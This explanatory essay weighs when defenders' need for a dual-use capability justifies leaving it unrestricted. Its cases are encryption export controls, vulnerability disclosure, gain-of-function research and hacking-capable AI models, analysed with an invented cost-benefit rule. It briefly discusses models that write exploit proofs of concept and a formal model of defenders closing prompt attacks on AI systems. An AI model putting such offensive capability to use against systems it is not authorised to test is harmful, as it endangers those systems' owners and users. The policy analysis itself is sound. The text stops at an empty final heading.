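# When the need for defensive uses justifies leaving a dangerous capability unrestricted

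## The argument and the four fields where it recurs

A *capability*, in this debate, is any tool, technique, model or piece of knowledge that people can use both to attack and to defend. A *restriction* is any rule or choice that limits who can obtain or use one, such as a ban, a license, secrecy, delayed publication or a block built into a product. When a government, a company or a scientific journal proposes a restriction, opponents often reply that defenders need the capability too, and that the restriction will hinder defenders more than attackers. People have made this argument about encryption software, the publication of security flaws, experiments that can make viruses more dangerous and, recently, AI models that can hack. The argument is about consequences, so whether it is right depends on facts about the particular attackers, defenders and rules.

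In June 2026, security professionals led by Alex Stamos, once Facebook's chief security officer, stated the argument clearly in an open letter. The US government had ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had complied by switching both off for everyone. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without "any real risk to justify it", as quoted in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The government relented about two weeks after the shutdown, as Fortune (2026) reported.

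In general form the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The capability has defensive uses.
2. Attackers will get it, or something as good, whatever the rule.
3. A restriction therefore binds mainly defenders.
4. So nobody should restrict it.

The critics of the June order supplied all three premises. For the first, Stamos told Axios that the White House seemed to have been alarmed by Fable's ability to write a "proof of concept" for a vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker could use. A proof of concept demonstrates that the flaw is real. It can serve as a blueprint for a break-in, but also helps a security team work out how to protect its systems. For the second, the signatories named other models that could do the same work, including Kimi 2.7, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify). For the third, Edgard Capdevielle,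 chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not."

Premises 1 and 2 are in tension. If other models can do what Fable does, attackers gain little from Fable, but defenders also lose little without it. Zack Korman, cofounder of the AI security startup Embroidery, complained that the letter's statements "contradict each other" and added that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway, because Anthropic reserved its hacking abilities for a small group of vetted organizations. The argument withstands this objection only if attackers can switch to the substitute more easily than defenders can. A bank's rules might forbid a Chinese model, for example, while criminals can ignore such rules. Premise 2 does not include this difference between the two sides, so premise 3 does not really follow from it and needs separate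 evidence.

### Four fields

The best-known short version of the argument comes from cryptography. Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), an email encryption program, and gave it away on the internet in 1991. In *Why I Wrote PGP*, he reworked an old slogan of American gun owners: "If privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy." Another version of the text, reproduced in Living Internet's *Pretty Good Privacy (PGP)*, adds that intelligence agencies, big arms and drug traffickers, defense contractors and oil companies had good cryptography, while ordinary people and grassroots political groups mostly did not, because they had no affordable version. This states premise 3 and gives a reason for it. Because price made the difference between the two sides, the objection to the June letter does not apply to Zimmermann's form of the argument.

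The defenders in this field are people and firms with messages to protect. The attackers are eavesdroppers: business rivals, organized crime, foreign intelligence services and, in Zimmermann's view, quite possibly the defenders' own government. Governments worried about different attackers. As The Independent's *Meet Big Brother's worst nightmare* summarizes their case, criminals and terrorists could download PGP as easily as anyone else, which threatened law enforcement and security. The US government restricted encryption software through export controls, which allow goods, software or technical knowledge to go abroad, or to a foreign national, only on terms the state sets. US rules treated encryption software much like munitions until the government dropped most of the controls at the end of 1999.

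A version of this argument arose in computer security in the same decade, and explaining it requires a few more terms. A vulnerability does no damage until someone writes an *exploit*, a working program or method that uses it to attack. The software's maker, or vendor, removes the vulnerability by issuing a *patch*, a correction that users then have to install. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the vendor does not yet know about. An *N-day* is one that is already public but still unpatched on some machines.

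People who found a security flaw used to report it only to the vendor or to a closed circle of experts. The full-disclosure movement, which gathered around an open mailing list called Bugtraq from 1993, wanted them to publish the details. Rauch (1999), in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, argued that attackers often have exploits for months or even years before the vendor hears of the problem, which undermines the assumption behind secrecy that the honest finder is the first. Bruce Schneier, in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, agreed and added that vendors have too little financial incentive to patch reliably unless publicity embarrasses them, because an unpatched flaw hurts users much more than it hurts the vendor. Schneier's addition goes further than the four-line argument, since on his account publication also causes vendors to provide the defense.

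The defenders are vendors and, above all, the administrators who run the machines. The attackers are people who break into computers, and they read the same mailing lists as the defenders. One administrator, who maintained a system with no vendor behind it, explained on Bugtraq in 1994 that without published details they could not tell whether the machine was vulnerable, let alone fix it. The restriction was mostly customary. Vendors, incident-response teams and the people who found flaws chose to keep quiet about them, and vendors occasionally threatened researchers with lawsuits.

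In virology the disputed capability is *gain-of-function research*, in the narrow sense of experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. *Virology under the Microscope* (Goodrum, Lowen and colleagues, 2023), a commentary by a large group of virologists, calls the phrase "very problematic and inexact", because biologists also give organisms new functions when they make cancer-killing viruses or drought-resistant crops. Almost all of the defensive argument appeared in 2012, after a US advisory board recommended that two teams cut key details from papers on bird flu. The board wanted to prevent replication "by those who would seek to do harm" (quoted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*). Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the teams, objected in the journal *Nature*. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison press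 release *Nature: Kawaoka authors commentary on flu research*, he argued that enough information was already public for someone to make a transmissible virus of this type, and that the cuts would hinder legitimate scientists without stopping anyone else. He was also concerned about natural threats, since influenza viruses mutate on their own, which rules can't prevent, and some of the mutations in question had already turned up in circulating strains.

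The attacker in this field may be a person with bad intentions or an evolving pathogen, and those who favor restriction add a third danger, an accidental release from a laboratory. The defenders are the researchers, vaccine developers and health agencies that prepare for outbreaks. Journals can refuse to print details, but funders have more power to restrict the work. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for research that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, where serious harm to society could follow. The seven include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and a changed host range. The ban does not cover privately funded work. The American Society for Microbiology responded that shutting down such research would impede the country's response to future outbreaks (ASM, 2026).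 Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, told Infection Control Today that ending the funding "undermines our primary defense" (*Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, 2026).

AI models are the newest case. The attackers are criminals and states that can use a model to carry out part of a break-in, and the defenders are security teams and programmers who use the same model to find flaws in their own code. Developers train or program their models to refuse certain requests and may reserve the strongest versions for vetted users, and a government can add its own restrictions, as happened in June 2026. Neither can recall an open-weight model once people have copies. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing in 2026 for CEPA, a policy institute, argues from this fact that policymakers should assume sophisticated attackers will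 eventually have capable models, which leaves only the question of whether defenders will have them too. In his view, restrictions may at best delay attackers and at worst leave defenders behind. But "eventually" could mean three weeks or three years, and the longer delay would give defenders far more time to prepare. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from the developer of ChatGPT, rests on similar beliefs, that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread within months and that AI already gives defenders new ways to repair weaknesses that have piled up for years.

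In all four fields, the argument comes largely from people whom the restriction would bind or who depend on those people. Rauch was a founder of the company that ran Bugtraq, Kawaoka was defending his own paper, and many of the signatories of the June letter work for security companies. This does not make them wrong, and their testimony on premise 1 deserves weight because they probably know better than anyone how a restriction hinders defenders. They have less of an advantage on premise 2, because it is hard for anyone outside an intelligence service to see what attackers already have.

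### Why cryptography is the odd one out

Zimmermann's side won, which makes cryptography an attractive precedent for people in the other fields, but it is a weaker precedent than it looks. Someone who encrypts a message is safer immediately, without further work by anyone, and a criminal who encrypts a message injures no one by doing so. The danger is that the police can no longer read what they might have read before, so a crime may go undetected or unpunished.

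An exploit or an enhanced pathogen can do harm directly, but a defender who holds one is no safer until someone writes a patch and users install it, or a laboratory turns its finding into a vaccine and people receive it. Premise 1 is close to true by definition for encryption, but for exploits and pathogens it is a factual claim about later steps, any of which can fail, while an attacker with a working exploit may have only one step left.

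AI models fall somewhere in between, depending on the task. A model that reads a company's code and repairs the flaws is close to a protective tool, whereas one that carries out a break-in from start to finish is a weapon. Stamos drew roughly this line in defending Fable 5, which he said could produce proofs of concept but, unlike the Mythos models, could not turn them into fully autonomous attacks. However, both tasks begin with the same search for flaws. Restricting the search hinders defenders as well as attackers, while restricting only the finished attack leaves a fairly skilled attacker most of what he needs.

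### The strong claim and the weak claim

People draw two different conclusions from the premises. The strong claim is that nobody should restrict the capability. The weak claim is that any restriction must make some allowance for defenders, such as an exemption, a license for qualified users or a time limit.

The slogans express the strong claim. "Only outlaws" implies that a law would not slow down any outlaw. Yet few people who argue this way hold the strong claim when they write at length. Schneier supports giving vendors a private head start before publication, provided that the threat to publish remains. Goodrum and colleagues write that the risks of some experiments clearly outweigh the benefits, and that there should be mechanisms to prevent them. The signatories of the June letter accepted restrictions "to the minimal extent necessary" for public safety. In its *Statement on the US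 government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but objected that this order had not come from a transparent and fair statutory process. Zimmermann comes closest to holding the strong claim. He welcomed the right to export encryption "with no upper limits on strength", which is less surprising because encryption was the protective capability.

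Those who favor restriction often accept the weak claim too. The US policy of July 2026 does not prohibit developing medical countermeasures, and it lets agencies fund borderline experiments if an independent body first finds that they fall outside the banned category. The American Society for Microbiology supports robust oversight of pathogen research. The two sides share a principle in their stated positions, but they disagree about whether a broadly worded list of seven outcomes is consistent with it.

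The two claims also need different evidence. The strong claim requires premise 2 to hold almost without exception, because a restriction that slows even some attackers has a benefit to weigh against what defenders lose. The word "mainly" in premise 3 already implies some such benefit. The weak claim is much easier to establish, but it settles less. Proving that defenders need exploits shows that some defenders should have them, but leaves open whether everyone should.

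An advocate can easily offer evidence of defensive need and then ask for a remedy that only the strong claim would justify. The June letter comes close to doing this, since its signatories wanted the order lifted entirely. That was the right demand if, as they maintained, the order addressed no real risk, but defenders' needs alone could not have justified it. If the risk had been real, those needs would have supported a narrower remedy, such as an exemption for security teams vetted by the government or Anthropic.

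## The conditions under which the argument holds

Defenders' needs may justify leaving a capability unrestricted, or only exempting defenders from a restriction, depending on two quantities. The *attacker delay* is how much later attackers obtain the capability, or an equal one, because of the restriction. The *defender loss* is the protection that defenders fail to achieve because the restriction keeps the capability from them. On security grounds, leaving the capability unrestricted is better when the defender loss exceeds the harm that the attacker delay prevents.

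### A rule for comparing the two

Let A be the *marginal risk* of a release, meaning the harm that attackers would do in a year if they had the capability, beyond what they could do with other available means. Let Δa be the share of the year for which the restriction denies attackers the capability. The restriction then prevents A × Δa of harm.

The defenders' side has more steps. Let V be the harm that defenders could prevent in a year if all their work with the capability succeeded. They could get some of that protection in a safer way, so V has to shrink by the *need*, n, which is the share of the defensive benefit that no safer substitute could provide. If a vaccine laboratory could learn half of what it wants to know from harmless fragments of a virus, n is 0.5. Some of the work also comes to nothing. The *conversion*, c, is the share of defenders' work with the capability that ends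 as protection in use, such as an installed patch or a deployed vaccine. Finally, Δd is the share of defenders' access that the restriction takes away. Multiplying these four gives the defender loss, and leaving the capability unrestricted is better, other costs aside, when

n × c × V × Δd > A × Δa

Restriction has other drawbacks, including the burden of enforcement, lost privacy and lost scientific or commercial value. These can decide a close case, but the rule leaves them out because the defensive argument is about security.

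The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose A is 100 and V is 80, in any unit of harm, n is 0.5 and c is 0.3. A broad restriction takes away 90 percent of defenders' access, so the defender loss is 0.5 × 0.3 × 80 × 0.9, or 10.8. *Selective access*, which gives the capability to vetted defenders and withholds it from others, cuts the share of access they lose to 20 percent.

| Invented case | Δa | Harm prevented | Δd | Defender loss | Better choice |
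|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month attacker delay | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 10.8 | Restrict |
| One-month attacker delay | 0.083 | 8.3 | 0.9 | 10.8 | Leave unrestricted |
| One-month delay with selective access | 0.083 | 8.3 | 0.2 | 2.4 | Restrict |

With these values the broad restriction breaks even at a delay of about 39 days. With selective access, nine days are enough.

In the six-month case, the restriction is worth having by a wide margin, even though it takes away 90 percent of the defenders' access and only half of the attackers'. Opponents of restrictions often treat such an imbalance as decisive, but most of what defenders lose here is work that they could have done more safely or that would never have protected anyone. If n and c were both 1, as they nearly are for a person who encrypts a message, the defender loss would be 72, and even a six-month delay would not justify the restriction.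 How much defensive work ends up protecting someone therefore matters as much as how long attackers have to wait.

Overstatements also compound when the estimates are multiplied. If an advocate of unrestricted access overstates n, c and V by 50% each, the estimated defender loss will be more than three times the true figure. Advocates of restriction can exaggerate only A and Δa, but A is often the hardest of these numbers to know, especially for attacks that have never happened.

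### Substitutes that only attackers can use

The rule quantifies the tension between the claims that defenders need a capability and that attackers will get it anyway. Suppose equal substitutes are freely available, so a restriction deprives each side of the capability for only 5 percent of the year, until they switch. With the invented numbers above, the restriction prevents 5 units of harm, and defenders lose 0.6 units of benefit. Both figures are small, but their ratio is the same as if the restriction had shut out both sides all year. Free substitutes shrink the restriction's net security benefit but do not reverse it, so the decision would probably depend on the cost of enforcement.

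The two claims are compatible only where attackers have sources that defenders lack, as with the bank that may not use a Chinese model. Those sources may also include stolen copies and trade among attackers. In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack (2004) distinguished public, restricted (such as an official sharing group) and underground markets for security information. He wrote that the public market clearly works more cheaply than the restricted one, but that it is hard to know how good the underground market is. An advocate who relies on this difference in sources therefore needs evidence about the underground market.

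Defenders sometimes have better sources of knowledge than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, observed that when AI is misused on a platform like Facebook, the defender is a company with many AI researchers, and may be the most likely to make the relevant discovery independently. Such a defender loses little when a publication is withheld. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of software has no research department and may lose more, so a single figure for Δd can hide very different losses among defenders.

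The same is true of attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against looking only at the most capable ones, since a state may be able to reproduce a result that most criminals could not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that states account for 60 of the 100 units of harm and criminals for the other 40, and that the restriction does not delay states but delays criminals by six months. It still prevents 20 units of harm, nearly twice the defender loss of 10.8, so there can be a good case for restriction even if sophisticated attackers will have the capability anyway.

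### Theories of offense, defense and disclosure

Several theories try to explain why a capability does more for one side than for the other. The oldest comes from the study of war, in the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 paper *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. The dilemma is that what one state does to protect itself often makes others less safe. Jervis argued that its severity depends partly on whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones and on the *offense-defense balance*, which for him meant whether taking territory is easier than holding it. One way to measure this balance is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack.

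Together these make four situations. States are safest when defense has the advantage and they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. They are in the most danger when attack has the advantage and the same weapons serve both purposes, because a state that wants only safety must then buy what an aggressor would buy. Where the weapons differ, restrictions are comparatively easy to design. A state cannot invade with fortifications, and most delegates at the disarmament conferences between the world wars agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were particularly valuable to an attacker. Exploits, transmissible viruses and hacking models serve both purposes, so a simple ban on the offensive kind is rarely possible.

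Jervis's discussion of tanks illustrates how a defender's need can depend on what the attacker has. Properly used, French tanks could have stopped the German advance in 1940. But France needed tanks only because Germany had them, whereas Germany would have needed tanks to break through even if France had none. Similarly, a security team wants a model that finds flaws partly because attackers may use such a model on the team's code. If a restriction kept the model from attackers, the team would need it less, so V and n depend on Δa. Defenders' need is greatest when attackers do have the capability, and in that case premise 2 supports premise 1. Influenza is different, because the virus keeps mutating whatever the rules are.

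Later writers doubt that the technology alone shows whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that computer networks favor attackers and nine that they favor defenders. For example, attackers need only one success and choose when to strike, while defenders design the network and can monitor it. He concluded that defining a single balance is probably not feasible, and that the useful question is which way a new development shifts it. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that technologies have no intrinsic balance, since the outcome depends largely on strategy and geopolitics. People with a great deal at stake have also misjudged the balance badly. Before 1914, most European decision-makers believed that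 attack had the advantage, but trenches and machine guns favored defenders.

Even a correct estimate of the balance is not enough to decide whether to restrict a capability. It helps to compare A with V, but not to determine how long a rule would delay attackers or how much access defenders would lose. If every attacker already has a capability, restricting it may be pointless even if it favors attack.

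Peter Swire, a legal scholar, came closer to the question of restriction in 2004 by asking when secrecy works. According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he started from two slogans that cannot both be right in general: "there is no security through obscurity," from computer security experts, and "loose lips sink ships," from the military. Swire considered how much a disclosure helps attackers separately from how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases.

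| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

The two slogans describe the open-source and military cases. Swire explained the difference mainly by how often an attacker can try. A hidden trap may work well against the first assault on a base, but attackers can easily probe a firewall or a mass-market program thousands of times and learn from each attempt. Secrecy also suits an army because it can identify its own members reliably and order them to improve their defenses. Disclosure does more good when many outsiders use a product and nobody can reach only the friendly ones or order them to act. In the terms of the rule, an army already has selective access, so it loses little through secrecy, and its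 chain of command probably keeps conversion high.

The hard disputes arise in the information-sharing case, where both effects are large and a ranking of "high" or "low" does not show which is larger. Shostack's main criticism was that it is harder than Swire had allowed to estimate how much attackers learn from each attack. A defender who believes that attackers will need weeks to work something out may make a bad decision. Swire agreed in a comment that this is often hard to estimate. Shostack also suggested that attackers need only sufficient information, because they can keep trying until something works. Swire replied that, to the extent that this is right, attackers are already closer to knowing what they need, and there is less reason to keep quiet.

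Shevlane and Dafoe replaced Swire's high and low rankings with a list of causes. For attackers, they ask whether they would get the knowledge without the publication, by discovering it or hearing of it from each other, and whether they could understand and apply it. Publication most helps attackers in what they call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who are skilled enough to use a result but not to find it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on the form of release. A scientific insight mainly helps people who are nearly able to do the research, whereas ready-made exploit code also helps people with hardly any skill. A developer who publishes a finding without its code can therefore delay unskilled attackers much more than skilled ones.

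On the defenders' side, they also ask whether an effective solution exists, how many more people would look for one after publication, and how hard the solution is to spread. The last two affect conversion, and fields can differ enormously. A programmer can often patch a software flaw within weeks, and automatic updates carry the patch to users. In 2003 the researcher Matt Blaze published a method for deriving a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand around the world. For some viruses, such as HIV, no one has developed a successful vaccine. The defensive argument is weaker still in nuclear engineering, where both V and n are close to zero, because no adequate protection exists against the bomb and a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

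Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a dispute that began in 2019, when OpenAI delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 text generators. Critics borrowed their case for openness from computer security, and Shevlane and Dafoe objected that nobody can assume that publishing AI research likewise helps defenders more than attackers. They tentatively expected publication to do net harm to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, because misuse often exploits social habits that are hard to change, as when criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. This reasoning applies less well to models that can hack, because they directly attack software, which Shevlane and Dafoe regard as comparatively easy to repair. The case for restricting such models must therefore rest more on how slowly repairs reach users.

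### Repairs that last and attackers who respond

The rule assumes that every month of access protects defenders equally, so half a year gives them half of V. This assumption is wrong when repairs last. If a capability can find only a limited number of flaws, defenders may find most of them in the first three months, and they would then lose far less than three quarters of V by going without it for the next nine. A head start can therefore be worth more to defenders than its share of the year.

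Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out a related consequence in a simple model. A system has N flaws. The attacker spends effort a and the defender effort d, where one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and each side searches at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. As long as neither side has found everything, the attacker can expect to hold

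a × (N − d) / N

flaws that the defender does not know about. With 10 flaws and equal effort of 2 on each side, that is 2 × 8/10, or 1.6. Raising both efforts to 5 gives the attacker 2.5, but at 8 the figure falls back to 1.6 and at 10 it is zero. More searching by both sides first helps the attacker, because the two rarely find the same flaws, and later helps the defender, who runs out of flaws to miss.

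Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling and give four conditions that are together sufficient for it. First, a defender who fully covers a point can hold it. Second, with enough investment, the defender can cover every point. Third, at lower investment, the attacker can find a gap. Fourth, the attack has some success if it gets through at even one point, and fails otherwise. They found a similar pattern in ground invasions, where a long enough defensive line leaves no gap to attack. Missile defense probably fails the second condition, since interceptors would get in each other's way before they could fill the sky. In that case, growth on both sides only helps the attacker. If the defender fires two interceptors at each missile and each has an even chance of hitting, a quarter of the missiles get through, which is 5 out of 20 and 50 out of 200.

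The model assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. Suppose they fix only 30 percent. When both sides' effort is 5, the attacker then has 4.25 usable flaws instead of 2.5, and when it is 10, he has 7 instead of none. The number never falls as effort rises, and in this version of the model it can fall only if defenders fix more than half of what they find. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises a similar difficulty, that the result matters in practice only if companies invest in defense.

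Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that no new flaws appear during the contest, and they expect a lasting defensive advantage only if defenders find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, state these conditions precisely for attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that trick a model. They prove that defenders will eventually close a finite set of attacks, with probability 1, if every remaining attack has at least some minimum chance of discovery in each round, each discovery leads to a working repair, and later updates do not undo earlier repairs. With N attacks and a minimum chance ε, the probability that any remain after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t. For 1,000 attacks and a 1 percent chance per round, about 990 rounds are enough to close them all with 95 percent probability. If the set of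 possible attacks keeps growing, defenders can still close each one eventually, but at every moment some attack may still be open.

Attackers also respond to what defenders do, so A and Δa can change after a restriction or a repair. Researchers built the model Grover to write fake news so that they could study it. They found that articles which passed Grover's own detector were harder for the detector to catch afterwards, unless they trained it on many of them. In the second part of their paper, Majumdar and Chavan model a defender who invests first and an attacker who then chooses how hard to search. The defender can sometimes make searching unprofitable, which is worth more than the individual repairs. Their simulations also show that faster repair may shorten break-ins without making them less likely. After a restriction, criminals who lose access to one model may put money into acquiring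 another.

When each holder of a capability can restrain only itself, each can be right to release it even though they would get a better result if they all withheld it. An AI company may expect its rivals to release an equal model in a month, so that withholding its own would delay attackers by only a month. With the invented numbers, withholding would prevent 8.3 units of harm while defenders would lose 10.8, so the company releases the model. But if every company withheld its model, the delay might be six months. That would prevent 50 units of harm, and defenders would lose at most 12 even if they lost all access.

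Whether a restriction makes sense may depend on who imposes it. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ignore what other researchers will publish and ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That is a good question for a government, a journal or an industry agreement, which can change what many people do, but a poor guide for a single developer whose rivals will certainly not follow. In that case, the restriction denies defenders access while hardly limiting attackers. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version partly to show that withholding the model was futile.

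### Irreversibility and the burden of proof

A company that withholds a model today can release it next month, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, a published exploit or a virus's genetic sequence once copies have spread. When A and V are uncertain, restriction therefore has an advantage that the rule omits, because waiting leaves time to learn more and decide again.

The advantage exists only if someone lifts the restriction in time. In the example's one-month case, the restriction fails because it denies defenders the capability for most of the year, although attackers have it after a month. If the authorities lifted the restriction as soon as attackers caught up, the defender loss would fall from 10.8 to 0.9 and the restriction would be clearly worthwhile. A restriction timed this well is a mistake only if a month of access is worth more to defenders, after adjusting for need and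 conversion, than to attackers. In practice, the authorities rarely know when attackers have caught up, and an agency that lifts a rule too early risks more blame than one that keeps it too long.

Irreversibility matters most when the worst outcome is a catastrophe, and people then disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Those who would put it on the releaser can argue that a small chance of disaster changes the calculation. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that A is 10,000 and not 100. The average value of A rises to 199, and a delay of one month now prevents 16.6 units of harm, more than the defender loss of 10.8. They can add that better tools may not save defenders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example that even a very capable AI system for predicting the behavior of proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic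 agent that someone designed with a weaker system. It concludes that the spread of models in fields that strongly favor attack, such as biotechnology, may be an unacceptable risk.

People who would put the burden of proof on the restrictor can use the same arithmetic. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance that V is 10,000, because the research would lead to a vaccine that stops a pandemic. The average value of V becomes 179.2, the defender loss rises to 24.2, and leaving the capability unrestricted is again the better choice. Deaths from a pandemic that a vaccine could have stopped are as irreversible as deaths from an attack. Nobody can prove that a capability will never cause a disaster, so demanding such proof would block much useful work. Governments also often hold the secret evidence about attackers and have little to lose by restricting too much. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security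 and Competitive Reasons*, Swire's sequel to his 2004 article, discusses the weak constraints on government secrecy.

Remote possibilities cannot settle whether to release or restrict a capability if each side counts only the ones that favor it. These possibilities are not always equally plausible, though. Unlike a finished weapon, a defensive breakthrough still requires that defenders need the capability and can turn it into a working defense in time. But a natural pandemic, which defenders might also need the capability to stop, requires no attacker. The case for making the releaser prove safety is strongest when a release could cause a far greater disaster than a restriction could, no effective defense is in sight, and the restriction has an end date. When that date arrives, it seems fair to make the restrictor show that attackers still lack the capability and that defenders have a workable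 way to get it.

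## Cryptography export controls, where the restricted tool is itself protective

Until the end of 1996, the US government classed most encryption products as munitions, and companies generally needed the State Department's permission to sell them abroad. From 1992, companies could export weak mass-market programs, those with secret keys no longer than 40 bits, under the Commerce Department's lighter rules. Americans could buy and use encryption of any strength at home. The fullest public account of this system is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), written by a committee that drew on law, intelligence and computer science. The committee found no specific analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

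### What a 40-bit key was worth

A key is a string of ones and zeros, called bits, that unlocks a message. An eavesdropper with no better method can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number to try. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days using a single $83,000 graphics computer, which could have tried every possible key in 15 days.

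Two years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a much faster machine for less than $250,000. It was designed to break the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit system that the government had adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. Officials had said that breaking one DES message would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers several months. EFF's machine tested 88 billion keys a second and found the right one in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys.

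| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try all of them at 88 billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12.5 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9.5 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^20 years |

A billion such machines would still need about 120 billion years for the 128-bit key, while using the longer key takes almost no extra computing time. Few technologies favor the defender so heavily by Jervis's measure, which compares what each side must spend to offset the other. The export rules removed most of this advantage from the products they allowed.

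The result also undercut a moderate proposal from 1996, when the National Research Council recommended making 56-bit DES products easy to export because they met most commercial needs. Any key length that only a government can break today will soon be within reach of a small organization, so export rules based on key length need constant revision.

### What the government hoped to gain

The controls were meant to hinder foreign governments, terrorists and criminals whose messages US agencies wanted to read. For a signals intelligence agency, reading those messages is itself a form of defense. Police similarly worried that encryption would keep them from reading messages in criminal investigations.

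According to the National Research Council, senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to intercept messages would inevitably decline, and they wanted to delay this. Licensing also gave the government a detailed look at each product before export. The committee agreed that keeping some controls would "buy time" for agencies to adapt. "Only outlaws will have privacy" is therefore a poor reply to the government's case, which depended only on delaying some outlaws' use of strong encryption.

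There is reasonable evidence that the controls kept some intelligence targets from using encryption. The committee concluded that they had significantly slowed the use of cryptography worldwide. US companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and very few foreign vendors offered ordinary programs, such as browsers or word processors, with encryption built in. Most people do not install a separate program to encrypt their messages, but they will use encryption if their ordinary software does it for them. The controls probably had the most effect on targets who were careless or poorly equipped, and the least on the major powers, which designed their own systems.

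The size of the effect is unclear because few people encrypted anything even in the United States, where they were free to. The committee attributed this partly to the controls and partly to a general lack of concern about security. The controls also weakened the software Americans used, so the United States is not a reliable comparison. Netscape offered a strong version of its browser in shops and a weak one on the internet, where foreigners could download it. Far more Americans had the weak version because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module that users could replace, but the committee expected that many would not.

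The government tried to give defenders selective access. Banks could obtain strong encryption, and foreign firms under American control usually could too, but vendors often could not find out in advance whether a foreign customer qualified. The rules hampered one multinational company's use of encryption at its customer support office in China because a Chinese company owned the site, and intruders copied files there that encryption would have helped to protect. Products that only verified a user's identity were exempt, but most sites that distributed Kerberos, a system for verifying users, stripped out all its cryptographic code to avoid trouble, which made it harder to use for this permitted purpose.

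### How much encryption was available abroad

Opponents of the controls relied heavily on counts of foreign products. The company Trusted Information Systems began a survey in 1993 and had found 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries by December 1997. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999) extended the count to 805 products from 35 countries. At least 167 of them used algorithms stronger than DES. Six countries, including Estonia, South Korea and Turkey, had joined the list in about 18 months.

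These numbers show that the controls could not stop a determined buyer, but they don't measure how many people used the products. The researchers gathered entries through mailing lists, trade publications and web searches. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the 1999 work, and two of the researchers worked for a company that sold encryption software. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products comparable in quality to American ones on average. But in 1996 a National Research Council committee had read a selection of brochures and manuals for foreign products and found serious mistakes, such as a British program that accepted a single-character key. The committee added that American products were not necessarily better.

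EFF's machine also made the count less useful. In 1997, 281 of the foreign products included DES, which nobody could call strong from July 1998 on. The 167 products with stronger algorithms are the better measure of what a foreign government or criminal group could have bought to keep its messages from US agencies. They are only about a fifth of the total, but a buyer who knows which to choose needs just one good product.

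Evidence suggests that the controls also created some of their own competition. A 1998 report by a government advisory committee, which Hoffman and colleagues reprinted, described Brokat, a German company that sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. In about four years it grew from almost nothing to 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market. A restriction can thus reduce how long it delays attackers by giving foreign firms a reason to supply the missing product. But Brokat took several years to become a major supplier, and its customers were banks rather than the targets of American intelligence.

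In 1994 officials ruled that anyone could export a textbook containing complete encryption programs, but that exporting the same programs on a diskette required a license. For people with some technical skill, the resulting delay could be as little as an afternoon of typing. Because the rules treated print and electronic copies differently, EFF published the design of its DES-cracking machine only on paper.

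### How the controls ended

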